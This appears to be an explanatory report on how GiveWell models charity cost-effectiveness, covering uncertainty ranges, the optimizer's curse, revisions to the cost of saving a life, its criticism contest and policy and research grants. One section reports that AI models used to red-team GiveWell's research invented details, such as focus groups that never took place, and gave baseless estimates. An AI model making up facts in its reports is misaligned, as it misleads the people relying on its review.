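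A cruder method is to run the model twice, once with every input at its pessimistic value and once with every input at its optimistic value. *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) contrasts this with carrying full distributions through the model. For nets in Uganda, setting all nine uncertain inputs to the worse end of GiveWell's ranges gives about 2x, and setting them to the better end gives about 76x. The simulated range of 7x to 27x is far narrower because worse values for some inputs are usually offset by better values for others. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all nine fall in their worst quarter is about one in 260,000.

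### Which inputs matter most for nets

Sensitivity analysis asks how much the result changes when the inputs do. The simplest version changes one input at a time. Doing this in the earlier reconstruction of the Uganda model, with GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentiles, gives the following:

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Result if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly malaria mortality, under five | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 9x to 27x |
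| Adjustment for displacing other funders | −33% | −58% to −14% | 11x to 23x |
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 to $30 | 13x to 22x |
| Years of effective cover | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 13x to 20x |
| Later income | 71% | 37% to 102% | 15x to 21x |
| Effect on malaria deaths | 51% | 45% to 58% | 16x to 20x |

The other three inputs each change the result by less than 2x in either direction. The effect of nets on deaths, which is estimated from randomized trials, changes it much less than the death rate or the guess about other funders does. That is a good reason to research death rates, as GiveWell has done since.

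Several entrants in GiveWell's 2022 criticism contest wanted it to do this sort of analysis routinely. GiveWell credits Alex Bates, along with Hannah Rokebrand and colleagues, with arguing that it was missing chances to direct research toward the inputs that matter most and to be open about the uncertainty in its results. Noah Haber went further and wanted uncertainty to change which programs get funded.

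### Why choosing the highest estimates favors lucky ones

Suppose that every program a funder considers is truly 8x and the bar is 10x, so none of them should get a grant. The funder's estimates are unbiased but noisy. With a standard error of 1x, a program clears the bar by luck about 2% of the time, and with a standard error of 4x, about 31% of the time. In the 4x case, the programs that clear the bar will have an average estimate of 12.6x, and the funder will be disappointed when they turn out to be 8x.

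James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that it arises even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the funder acts only on the high ones. How much harm it does depends on the programs, but titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* advises worrying more about it when the estimates are more uncertain.

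Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* applies this to GiveWell. Haber argues that choosing programs by best guesses alone is risk-seeking in practice, though it may seem risk-neutral, and that it favors weaker programs as well as more uncertain ones. Haber proposed simulating each model and deciding by a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th, which a program has an 80% chance of beating. Haber also suggested looking at the probability that a program beats cash transfers. The essay shared first place in the contest and won $20,000, and GiveWell said it had raised issues worth considering.

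One reader objected that the curse does little harm if a few programs are far better than the rest. If programs follow a bell curve, the one at the 99th percentile might score 4.5 and the one at the 95th 3.5, so a modest error could reverse their order. On a more lopsided curve, they might score 17.5 and 7.5, a gap too large for a modest error to reverse. Haber agreed that the real distributions are probably lopsided, but replied that a rule based on the low end doesn't depend on how long the upper tail is.

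The objection is a reason to trust GiveWell to tell excellent programs from ordinary ones. But GiveWell usually has to decide whether a program that already looks good meets its funding bar, or which of several good programs to expand, and the objection is less reassuring about those decisions. The range of 7x to 27x for nets overlaps with the best guesses for most of the other programs GiveWell funds.

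### What the re-analyses found

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours in 2022 rebuilding GiveWell's models of five charities with a probability distribution for every input. They kept GiveWell's own values as the means, so the exercise mainly tested what simulation adds. GiveWell then valued cash at 0.00335 units per dollar, and dividing their results by that gives these multiples:

| Charity | GiveWell's figure | Simulated mean | 95% range |
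|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | 16.1x | 18.2x | 13.9x to 24.4x |
| New Incentives | 13.7x | 15.6x | 4.1x to 34.9x |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 11.2x | 11.5x | 7.0x to 18.4x |
| Malaria Consortium | 9.3x | 9.5x | 5.9x to 13.5x |
| GiveDirectly | 1.0x | 1.1x | 0.5x to 2.0x |

The simulated means are 2% to 14% higher than GiveWell's figures, and the charities rank in the same order. So multiplying best guesses seems to have lost little accuracy here. Changing a formula had a similar effect to simulating the whole model. GiveDirectly's result rose by 11% when Nolan used a different curve for how much people gain from extra consumption, and by 7% with simulation.

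Nolan and colleagues were more interested in the value of further research. In each run of the simulation, they picked the best charity, as a funder with perfect knowledge would. This produced about 0.069 units per dollar on average, compared with 0.061 from always choosing Helen Keller Intl. Perfect knowledge would therefore be worth at most 11.3% of the money GiveWell directs. Removing the uncertainty about New Incentives alone would be worth 10.3%, compared with 0.4% for the Against Malaria Foundation. Real research never removes all uncertainty, so they suggested spending about a tenth of the maximum, a rule of thumb from the consultant Douglas Hubbard. A reader asked what evidence supported this rule.

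The same method can identify the individual inputs most worth researching. Rokebrand spent three days on a rough model of the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and tries to prevent a childbirth injury. In that model, those inputs were the number of midwives the foundation trains each year and how much of their careers the midwives spend working elsewhere.

The 11.3% is probably too high. It assumes that a funder would give everything to the best charity. Nolan and colleagues also drew moral weights separately for each model, so in a single run a child's life could be worth more when nets saved it than when vitamin A did. This changes the ranking in ways that no research could find. They acknowledged the problem and said their figures should come down, but didn't know by how much.

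The narrow 95% range for Helen Keller Intl also deserves suspicion, because a simulation will produce too narrow a range if the person setting it up was too confident about the inputs. One reader took the range to mean that the charity more or less dominated the others. GiveWell later cut its estimate for one of the charity's Nigerian grants from 24x to between 2x and 11x, though this isn't a fair test of the range, which was for an average over several countries.

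In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao then tried correcting for the optimizer's curse. Rao combined each result with a prior centered on 0.01 units per dollar (about 3x) with a standard deviation of 0.005. New Incentives fell from second place to fourth because its range was wide.

This result depends mostly on the prior. Repeating the calculation from the published ranges puts New Incentives at about 3x and even Helen Keller Intl below 7x. With a prior eight times as wide, New Incentives stays second. Rao called the approach rough and no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. GiveWell later raised its estimate for a New Incentives grant from 11x to 25x, though one grant isn't enough to show which ranking was right.

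### GiveWell's objection to ranking by a low percentile

GiveWell replied in December 2023 through Adam Salisbury, one of its researchers. Salisbury accepted that the curse would be a big problem if GiveWell put published effects and charities' reported costs straight into its models. But GiveWell mostly shrinks doubtful inputs first, as it does with the income gain from deworming. Ranking programs by their 20th percentile would penalize deworming twice for the same doubt.

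After properly discounting two programs, a researcher might find that one has a mean of 10x and a 20th percentile of 4x, while the other has a mean of 8x and a 20th percentile of 7x. Haber's rule would choose the second and give up a fifth of the expected good. Some funders might accept that loss to avoid a bad result, but choosing the second program wouldn't correct an error in the estimates. GiveWell would rather remove its discounts and shrink the final result toward a prior chosen for each program, though it thinks people judge single inputs better than final results.

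Comparing programs by a low percentile can also be unfair, since the percentile depends on how many doubts the analyst has included. Rao gives the example of one charity whose trials took place in a different city and used different methods, and another whose trials were small but closely matched its program. If the analyst simulates only the trials' published margins of error, the second charity looks more uncertain, although the first may well be the more uncertain one.

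GiveWell is right about double counting as long as its discounts are about the right size and cover all the noisy inputs. It admitted that they didn't cover all of them, because it had used raw data on insecticide resistance and rotavirus and had not checked every assumption in its models. Haber's rule would not have fixed the error in the resistance data. That error probably made nets in Chad look less effective than they were, and using a low percentile would have made them look even less effective. GiveWell also said that it could not prove its approach was better.

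### What GiveWell adopted

GiveWell agreed to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and to run simple simulations for some models, including those of its Top Charities. It planned to keep ranking programs by best guess, so it didn't expect large changes in its grants. It hoped the ranges would expose mistakes and remind its staff how uncertain the results were.

GiveWell says its researchers set the percentiles by judgment because most inputs, including the chance that another funder would have paid, have no statistical margin of error. When a trial does report one, it leaves out doubts about how the study was run. GiveWell also decided to keep using spreadsheets rather than switch to computer code. A reader replied that spreadsheets invite errors because an empty cell usually counts as zero without warning, but conceded that studies have found roughly similar error rates in code.

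GiveWell carried out only part of the plan at first. An anonymous forum post, *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their …*, counted GiveWell's grants up to June 2024 and found no investigation that modeled the full uncertainty. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, replied that GiveWell had added the checks on single inputs but not the ranges for final results, and that it should add those too. GiveWell had run into technical problems with the full analyses and had put updating its reports first. Cohen promised ranges for the Top Charities and for new reports. GiveWell's write-up of its December 2024 vitamin A grant again shows the result of changing one input at a time.

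### What a range leaves out

A simulation can only vary what is in the model. The Uganda table had no separate row for children who would have slept under a net anyway, so the range of 7x to 27x does not explicitly reflect uncertainty about how many there were. GiveWell later had to lower its estimates for nets because it had underestimated the number of these children. Leaving out a benefit would similarly distort both the best guess and the range.

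Errors that many inputs or programs share are also hard to capture. If a source of mortality data is wrong for a whole region, the estimates for nets and for seasonal malaria medicine there are wrong in the same direction. If a modeler simulates each program separately, funding both looks less risky than it is. The modeler can link the inputs, but has to guess how strongly they are correlated.

The results also depend on the shape of each distribution. GiveWell's figures for malaria mortality in Uganda (0.3%, 0.6% and 0.9%) fit a bell curve exactly, but it would give a 9% chance that the death rate is below zero. A lopsided curve avoids this and changes the final range. Więcek also got quite different results for chlorination after trying other families of distributions.

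If the percentiles are well judged, about half of the true values should fall between the 25th and the 75th. GiveWell can check this later for costs, coverage and how long nets last, but it will rarely learn the true effect on deaths or what another funder would have done.

GiveWell therefore also relies on expert opinion, a charity's track record and whether the case for a program makes sense without the model. While preparing its reply, it spoke to decision-makers at three investment firms and a health nonprofit, and none would base a decision entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell admits it has no settled way to weigh these considerations consistently across grants.

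## How the cost of saving a life has been revised and errors found

GiveWell can seldom test its ranges against the true values, so the next best check is how far its estimates have moved. It has published a cost per life saved since 2009, and the figure rose from $545 to $5,500, then fell partway back.

### The published figures

GiveWell's top recommendation in 2009 was VillageReach, which works to raise vaccination rates. VillageReach estimated its cost per life saved at less than $200, while GiveWell used $545, which it considered conservative. Two years later, GiveWell reassessed the evidence and decided that the Against Malaria Foundation was a better choice and had been all along.

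The foundation's estimates were also more optimistic than GiveWell's. In a comment on the GiveWell blog, it objected to an early estimate of $1,700 per life saved, arguing that every 20 to 100 nets saved a life, at a cost of $100 to $500. For a 2020 grant in Guinea, GiveWell expected 1.6 million nets to save about 1,700 lives, or one life for every 940 nets.

Other figures in the table below come from *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, which records the figures on GiveWell's website in July 2015, and from *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, a GiveWell page for donors. GiveWell's *Corrections in our review of Development Media International* (2015) covers a charity that broadcasts radio dramas with health advice.

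| Date | Charity and program | Cost per life saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | VillageReach, vaccination | $545 | GiveWell |
| End of 2011 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets | $1,600 | GiveWell |
| End of 2012 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets | $2,300 | GiveWell |
| December 2014 | Development Media International, radio | $5,236 | GiveWell |
| June 2015 | The same, after corrections | $7,264 | GiveWell |
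| July 2015 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets | $3,340 | *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* |
| 2020 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets in Guinea | $4,500 | GiveWell |
| 2021 | Against Malaria Foundation, average | $5,500 | GiveWell |
| 2022 | Malaria Consortium, average | $5,000 | GiveWell |
| 2022 | New Incentives, average | $5,000 | GiveWell |
| 2022 | Helen Keller Intl, average | $4,000 | GiveWell |
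| December 2023 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets in Uganda | $5,000 | GiveWell's report on nets |
| March 2024 | Malaria Consortium, one grant | $3,132 | GiveWell |
| 2024 | Malaria Consortium, Nigeria | $3,000 | GiveWell |
| May 2026 | Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the DRC | about $4,100 | $276 million ÷ 67,000 deaths |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2011 and 2012 figures for nets are estimates of what an extra donation would achieve, while those for 2021 and 2022 are averages that GiveWell rounded up to the next $500. GiveWell has also published the cost of an outcome "as good as" saving a life, a measure that also counts higher incomes. In 2016 that cost was $890, while saving an actual life cost $3,000 to $5,000.

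The headline cost of saving a life also depends on which grant GiveWell uses as its example. Its page for donors featured the Guinea grant until early 2024, then switched to malaria medicine in Nigeria. The headline cost fell from $4,500 to $3,000, although nobody had found a cheaper way to save lives with nets. The Top Charities' figures also cover less of GiveWell's work than before, because GiveWell directed most of its 2025 money to other programs (GiveWell, 2026).

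GiveWell states each figure in the dollars of the year it made the estimate. US consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between mid-2015 and mid-2026, so the $3,340 estimate for nets would be about $4,700 in mid-2026 dollars, somewhat more than the DRC campaign costs per life saved. Inflation explains very little of the earlier increase, because the estimate for nets doubled between 2011 and 2015 while prices rose by about 5%.

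### Why the figures changed

The cost per life saved is the cost of treating one child multiplied by the number of children treated for each life saved. In 2022 Malaria Consortium's seasonal medicine cost about $7 per child and $5,000 per life saved, which means treating roughly 700 children to save one life. For the March 2024 grant, GiveWell used $7.92 per child and expected to save one life for every 395 children treated. The cost per child had risen 13%, but the cost per life had fallen by more than a third. Some of that fall is due to rounding, since the 2022 figures are consistent with treating anywhere from 600 to 770 children per life saved. Most of it probably reflects where the grant went and how GiveWell now estimates malaria deaths. In the Burkina Faso part of the grant, treating a child cost $10.84, well above average, but GiveWell expected to save one life for every 307 children,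 so the cost per life was $3,328.

Large changes can also cancel out. The next table shows GiveWell's 2023 inputs for nets in Uganda being replaced, one at a time, with those it used for Ituri in the DRC in 2025.

| Input | Uganda, 2023 | Ituri, 2025 | Effect on cost per death | Running cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | $3,390 |
| Cost per child reached | $22.15 | $24 | +8% | $3,680 |
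| Children with a net anyway | no separate row | 24% | +32% | $4,840 |
| Years of effective cover | 2.0 | 1.5 | +33% | $6,450 |
| Yearly malaria mortality | 0.64% | 1.1% | −42% | $3,750 |
| Effect of nets | 51% | 50% | +2% | $3,830 |

The total, before later adjustments, rises by only 13%, because Ituri's higher death rate almost offsets the changes in the rows for existing nets and how long nets last. A stable headline figure is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are stable. The table compares two different places, so it mixes real local differences with changes in GiveWell's method.

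New evidence changed the estimates for chlorinated water and for vitamin A in Nigeria. Costs also depend on how a program is delivered. GiveWell reports that adding vitamin A to existing campaigns for seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria cut the cost per supplement from $0.65 to $0.50. In general, GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time.

### Mistakes GiveWell found itself

The best-documented correction is to GiveWell's estimate for Development Media International. GiveWell had credited the charity with getting more parents to finish a course of malaria medicine, because it thought the charity's broadcasts included that advice. When an analyst rechecked the spreadsheet in 2015, GiveWell asked the charity and learned that the broadcasts did not. Removing the credit raised the estimated cost of saving a life by 39%, from $5,236 to $7,264.

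The analyst had also found errors in the rows that calculated this credit. Two formulas left out a guess that, 25% of the time, stopping the medicine early is as bad as not taking it. Fixing only these formulas would have raised the estimate to $6,607. Another cell used the upper bound for malaria deaths in Cameroon (18,724) instead of the central estimate (9,214), and fixing only that cell would have given $5,899. Neither error affected the headline estimate once GiveWell dropped the credit. A side calculation for Burkina Faso had used Cameroon's data, so it put the cost of saving a life there at $1,006 instead of $446.

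GiveWell kept its opinion of the charity because it had bigger doubts about other inputs. GiveWell's model predicted a 3.2% fall in child deaths, while the charity predicted 10% to 20%. Using the charity's forecast and changing nothing else would give a cost of roughly $1,200 to $2,300 per life. This disagreement was far larger than all the spreadsheet errors.

Most other mistakes of this kind have been smaller. In 2018, GiveWell counted one funding gap twice and so recommended $10.4 million for a deworming program instead of $10.3 million. One exception came in 2012, when GiveWell raised its estimate of the cost of saving a life with nets from $1,600 to $2,300 after an analyst found a problem while checking its page on nets.

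GiveWell once spent months tracing another group's estimate that deworming cost $3.41 per year of healthy life saved. The underlying spreadsheet contained five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, almost a hundred times as much. GiveWell had to correspond with six scholars connected with the estimate before it could see the file, whereas its own spreadsheets are public.

### The Change Our Mind contest

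In September 2022 GiveWell offered prizes for criticism of its cost-effectiveness models. Each entry had to propose a change that could materially change a result. In an exchange in GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022), Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the institute's work on therapy and life satisfaction seemed to fall outside the rules. GiveWell replied that it wanted criticism that it could evaluate fairly easily and that was likely to affect its upcoming grants.

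GiveWell's contest received 49 entries. Two won $20,000 each, eight received honorable mentions worth $5,000 each, and the other 39 received $500 each. GiveWell also paid $20,000 for the earlier critique that had inspired the contest, bringing the total to $119,500. One researcher read every entry and logged 100 separate suggestions.

GiveWell expected the entries to lead to only modest changes, and it did not expect to add or drop any recommended charity. It thought the winning entry on chlorination would move its estimate for the dispensers by 5% to 10%, and that the other winner, on uncertainty, might change its general approach. Isobel Phillips argued that better modeling of insecticide resistance could change the cost per life saved by nets by up to 20%. Akash Kulgod argued that adding iron to flour in India was less cost-effective than GiveWell believed. GiveWell looked into this but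 expected to keep roughly the same view.

Several entrants had misread the models. Some proposed changes that GiveWell had already made in a separate spreadsheet. Others wrongly believed that its model of nets left out indirect malaria deaths. That calculation was badly structured, though, and GiveWell had left a corrected version unpublished for several months.

Bates made the same mistake in *Alex Bates Change Our Mind Contest entry*, despite checking the 2022 spreadsheet cell by cell, as a health economist would review a colleague's model. Bates rebuilt the whole model and mostly got results within 35% of GiveWell's. The estimate for nets was much higher because Bates added half an indirect death for every malaria death prevented, as GiveWell did for seasonal medicine. GiveWell replied that its figure for nets already included indirect deaths, because it was based on trials that measured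 deaths from all causes. Bates accepted this.

GiveWell also rejected most of the other points. Bates thought it was inconsistent to divide a cash transfer among 4.7 household members but multiply a dewormed worker's extra income by 2. GiveWell said the difference was deliberate, because a 10% raise for one of two earners can't make the whole family 10% richer. Bates still considered the methods inconsistent, and the choice affects how deworming compares with cash.

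GiveWell did accept that its spreadsheet combined some percentages incorrectly. If 10% of a grant may go missing and monitoring results are false 5% of the time, the combined loss is 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95), but the spreadsheet added the two and got 15%. GiveWell thought that fixing these calculations might change some estimates by around 5%, and left them alone because a change of that size would seldom affect a grant decision. It also agreed that typing numbers directly into formulas was bad practice, but found no errors caused by it.

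An outside professional checked the model line by line and found almost no arithmetic errors that mattered, which is good evidence that the arithmetic is sound. But the most serious alleged error came from a misunderstanding, so the model may be hard for outsiders to follow.

### Whether the benefits of deworming fade

Disputes about assumptions have changed estimates more than formula errors have. McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute wrote the critique that inspired the contest. They noticed that GiveWell assumed deworming raises income by the same percentage for 40 years. In the Kenyan study, the gain shrank at each follow-up, by about 12% a year. They calculated that such a decline would cut the total benefit by 60% and put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its 10x bar.

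One can check this with a standard formula. If the first year's benefit is b, the total over 40 years is:

total = b × (1 − r⁴⁰) ÷ (1 − r), where r = (1 − yearly decline) ÷ (1 + discount rate)

GiveWell discounts future income gains by 4% a year.

| Assumption | Total benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Constant benefit | 20.6 × b | |
| Declines 12% a year, starting from b | 6.5 × b | −68% |
| Declines 12% a year, starting from 2b | 13.0 × b | −37% |
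| Average of the first and third rows | 16.8 × b | −18% |

(The published 60% is lower than 68% because it applies the discount only to the constant benefit.)

The third row reflects the main objection from GiveWell's Alex Cohen. GiveWell's b was an average over all three follow-ups. If the benefit really declines, it must have started above that average, and Cohen estimated that it started at about twice the average. McGuire later agreed this was reasonable. Cohen also thought the decline might be due to chance, since it rested on a few imprecise measurements, so GiveWell would give it only partial weight. The last row gives equal weight to decline and no decline.

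Cohen also argued that the 87% discount GiveWell already applied to the Kenyan result should be smaller if the measured effect is smaller, because GiveWell starts from a skeptical prior. In Cohen's example, the prior is 0.5 and a study finds an effect of 10, so the combined estimate is about 1.1. If the study finds 5 instead, the estimate is about 0.8, so halving the study's result lowers the estimate by less than 30%.

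McGuire and colleagues had objected to this in advance, finding it suspicious to change one adjustment to rescue a plausible result after finding a fault in another. Cohen's mathematics is sound, but it protects against wishful thinking only if the prior is on record before the argument starts, and GiveWell had not publicly explained its reasoning about the decline. GiveWell's best guess was that accounting for the decline would lower deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. Had it made that adjustment from late 2019, it would have given $2 million to $8 million less to deworming, out of $55 million.

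The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* lists more objections. Ten of the twelve concern particular inputs for malaria prevention, cash transfers or deworming. The first is that 34% of the estimated benefit of nets comes from higher income later in life. Removing that benefit would reduce the estimate more than correcting any arithmetical error found in the contest. GiveWell has since made its income estimates more consistent, and higher income now accounts for 20% to 30% of the benefits across its Top Charities, compared with 10% to 40% before.

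### The mistakes page and the red teams

GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes, last updated in November 2025. The list leaves out small research errors and includes those that might change how much people trust GiveWell's work. Most entries under "major issues" concern publishing, hiring and communication. Errors in the models for nets and vitamin A appear under "smaller issues", although they changed the estimates by 15% to 30%. GiveWell also admits to gaps in publication that limit outside scrutiny. It has not published the vast majority of the reviews of possible programs that it began in 2016, and in November 2025 it had 22 grants whose explanations were still unpublished after three months.

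Separate changelogs record revisions to the models. In 2019, GiveWell revised the malaria death rates, the cost per net and the adjustment for insecticide resistance, all for the same charity. Most entries are updates like these rather than corrections. The changelogs also make repeated problems visible, such as those with the insecticide resistance adjustment. GiveWell corrected an error in it in November 2020, Phillips criticized it in 2022, and in December 2023 GiveWell admitted it had been averaging very noisy tests.

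In 2023 GiveWell also began "red teaming" its Top Charities by assigning staff to look for faults in its own research. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. By December 2025 GiveWell could estimate the size of several of these problems.

| Issue | Change in cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Many children would have had nets anyway | Nets: −20% to −25% |
| An antibiotic program prevents some of the same deaths as vitamin A | Vitamin A: about −15% |
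| Vaccination was rising more slowly without payments than assumed | New Incentives: +8% to +20% |
| The effect of eventually ending the payments | New Incentives: −10% to −30% in new states |

GiveWell had expected the vaccination trend to count against New Incentives, because some surveys suggested that coverage was rising by 5 percentage points a year without the program, rather than about 1.5. A closer look at surveys from 2013 to 2023 suggested that the trend counted in the program's favor instead.

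The whole exercise led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants it would otherwise have rejected and to reject about $20 million it would otherwise have made, out of roughly $340 million in 2024. The correction for nets changed no funding decisions, probably because it lowered the estimates in every country by a similar amount and the campaigns still met GiveWell's funding threshold. Decisions changed mainly where GiveWell revised its estimate of death rates in one place. For instance, it decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria, after finding that it had overestimated malaria there.

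### AI models as reviewers

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tried using AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to red-team its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (GiveWell, 2025) describes how staff gave a model their reports and a summary of the academic literature. They told it to list 20 to 30 criticisms, discard those the reports already dealt with, and keep the best 15. Each review took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly spent reading the output.

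About 15% of the criticisms were useful. Across six program areas, staff found six worthwhile points that they hadn't considered. One was that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is at its lowest, so some would gain weight anyway. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. Another was that better housing may explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to nets. The models' output also included problems that staff had found by other means but had left out of the material they supplied.

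The models made up some details, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place, and their estimates of how much a problem would change cost-effectiveness had no solid basis. GiveWell therefore has no figure for how much this work changed its estimates, and it did not expect major changes to its grants. By December 2025, its staff had the impression that about 30% of the criticisms were useful. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* attributes these limitations to how GiveWell used the models, and its author built a six-stage system of AI agents as an alternative. In autumn 2026, GiveWell said it was developing its own AI tool to check its work for errors.

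### Whether the revisions exceed the stated uncertainty

For most of this history, GiveWell published no error range against which to judge a revision. When a reader suggested giving the $7,264 estimate as $7,000 plus or minus $500, a GiveWell analyst replied that GiveWell had no method for setting such margins. The exact figure implied more precision than the estimate had, and the correction had just changed it by $2,028.

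In December 2023, GiveWell's best guess for the cost-effectiveness of nets in Uganda was 18x, with a range of 7x to 27x. So far the estimate has stayed well within that range, falling to about 14x after taking 20% to 25% off for children who would have had nets anyway. But the range only allows for a fall of about 60% or a rise of 50%, and estimates for other programs have changed by more than that. GiveWell's estimate for its vitamin A grant in Nigeria fell by about three quarters, and its estimate for New Incentives more than doubled.

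Two changes this large suggest that a range as wide as the one for nets would have been too narrow for those grants. A later estimate resolves only some of the uncertainty, so revisions should usually be smaller than the full uncertainty. However, applying the range for nets to those grants is crude, and such a range should exclude the true value half the time anyway.

GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with nets rose at every revision from 2011 to 2021. If errors had been equally likely in either direction, the revisions should have lowered the estimate about as often as they raised it. The repeated increases would be expected if GiveWell tended to pick programs whose estimates were too favorable. Since then, its revisions have gone both ways, and GiveWell now also counts underestimating a program's cost-effectiveness as an error, because it can lead to giving a good program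 too little.

Deworming is the clearest case in which GiveWell's stated uncertainty was wide enough to cover a later revision. GiveWell already considered a sixfold range reasonable for the share of the Kenyan income gain to count in its estimate. The critique that the benefits fade changed its best guess by far less than that.

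## Grants for new programs, policy change and research

GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025, and about $309 million of that, or 74%, went to programs other than its Top Charities, up from 29% in 2022. Much of the $309 million paid for programs such as vaccination and treating malnourished children, which GiveWell models in much the same way as bed nets. But GiveWell also funds research, efforts to change laws, and pilots of programs that may never grow, and it scores these in multiples of the same benchmark.

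In autumn 2026, GiveWell recommended the All Grants Fund because it wanted to be free to move money to wherever it would do the most good. For the previous three years, it had told donors to choose a fund according to how much certainty they wanted. GiveWell now expects to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032 and more than $1 billion for other areas in 2027. On its *All Grants Fund* page, last updated in July 2025, GiveWell also argues that the fund's grants, taken together, are the best use of an extra dollar.

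### A policy grant: banning the deadliest pesticides

A review of data from 2010 to 2014 estimated that between 110,000 and 168,000 people a year died by suicide using pesticides. The Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, at the University of Edinburgh, finds out which products cause the most deaths in a country and helps its government ban them. Many attempts are impulsive, and people tend to use whatever is at hand, so more people survive if farms stock products that are less toxic. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention — General Support (January 2021)* explains a grant to the centre of about $7 million over three years.

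Researchers can't randomly assign countries to ban pesticides, so GiveWell relied on studies of suicide rates before and after bans, especially in Sri Lanka, where the rate halved between 1995 and 2005. These studies had no comparison group, and some Sri Lankan bans were not followed by a decline. GiveWell still found the evidence compelling because it fits with hospital data, which suggest that the likely substitutes in Nepal are about 80% less deadly than the products banned there. Researchers tested an alternative, lockable storage boxes for pesticides, in a large randomized trial and found no clear effect.

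The core of GiveWell's model is:

expected deaths averted = chance of a ban × years by which it comes sooner × deaths averted per year

GiveWell assumed that any ban would come nine years sooner because of the center. It gave separate probabilities to small and large successes, which the table combines into an average.

| Place | Chance of policy change | Deaths averted per year if it happens | Expected deaths averted in total |
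|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 60% | about 110 | 521 |
| Nepal | 60% | about 135 | 753 |
| Maharashtra, India | 50% | about 890 | 3,831 |
| China | 30% | about 5,600 | 13,477 |
| Other countries | 50% | about 1,700 | 7,356 |

For China, 30% × 9 × 5,600 is about 15,100. GiveWell's figure is lower because it expected pesticide suicides there to decline anyway.

The total is about 25,900 deaths averted for $7.2 million, or roughly $280 each. GiveWell valued averting one of these deaths at 66.4 units, 80% of the value it gives to averting an adult's death from malaria, which puts the grant's cost-effectiveness at 70x. Further adjustments, mainly a 30% cut for possible harm to farming, lower this to about 52x.

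More than half of the expected benefit comes from China, where the center had not yet started work. The nine-year figure is also a guess. GiveWell started with ten years as a reasonable default for policy change, then subtracted one because countries were already moving toward stricter rules. If the true figure were three years, the estimate would fall to about 17x. If the chances of success were also half as large, it would fall to about 9x.

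The farming adjustment may be the weakest part. GiveWell calculated that a 1% fall in farm revenue in India would cancel out the benefit of reducing pesticide suicides there by 60%. Studies in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no visible effect of bans on harvests, but they could easily have missed a 1% fall, which could be enough to cancel out most of the benefit.

### A research grant: the malaria medicine trial in Malawi

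A study can be worth paying for even if it helps nobody directly, because it may lead GiveWell to spend later money better:

value of a study = chance that it changes a decision × money moved × gain per dollar

Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives the example of a $2 million study with a 30% chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year for ten years from programs at 10x to one at 11x. At GiveWell's 4% discount rate, the ten years of funding are worth about $81 million today. Multiplying that by 30% and by the 1x gain, then dividing by the study's $2 million cost, gives about 12x.

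GiveWell is spending about $7 million on a trial of preventive malaria drugs in around 7,000 children under five in Malawi. The trial was due to start in December 2026. Seasonal malaria medicine usually combines sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine with amodiaquine, but malaria parasites in eastern and southern Africa are widely resistant to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. The combination still seemed to work in trials in Uganda and Mozambique, but perhaps only because of the amodiaquine. Many countries keep amodiaquine as a backup treatment, and giving it to millions of children without an effective partner drug could make parasites resistant to it. The trial will test both drugs and a third, chloroquine, alone and in combination.

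John Macke, a senior researcher at GiveWell, offered a rough way to judge whether the trial is worth its cost. At $5,000 per life saved, $7 million would save 1,400 lives if GiveWell spent it on existing programs, so the trial has to lead to at least that many extra lives saved. It might do so by revealing $25 million a year of new opportunities to save a life for $4,000 instead of $5,000. That money would save 6,250 lives a year instead of 5,000, and the extra 1,250 lives a year would add up to 1,400 in a little over a year.

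Macke didn't say how likely this was. If the better opportunities lasted ten years, a chance of about one in seven would be enough, after discounting at 4%. The possible gains are also larger than in Macke's example. If sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine alone prevents 25% to 30% of malaria cases, GiveWell might be able to spend $100 million a year on it. But the results may not change what anybody does. GiveWell raised that possibility in August 2025, when it paid $69,050 for a study of hospital records to help plan the trial.

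GiveWell modeled how a $3.8 million trial of reading glasses might change its funding decisions. With a future bar of 10x, it estimated a 20% chance that the trial would lead it to put more money into glasses, a 20% chance that it would take money away, and a 60% chance of no change. About 70% of the trial's value came from the chance of a disappointing result, because GiveWell expected to fund glasses heavily without a trial. It cut the estimate by 20% in case the trial's result was wrong, and the final figure was 13x. GiveWell assumed that each dollar moved gains one multiple, as in Brown's example. Nobody has measured that gain, and if it were two multiples, the trial's estimated value would double.

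### New programs: pilots of chlorinated water

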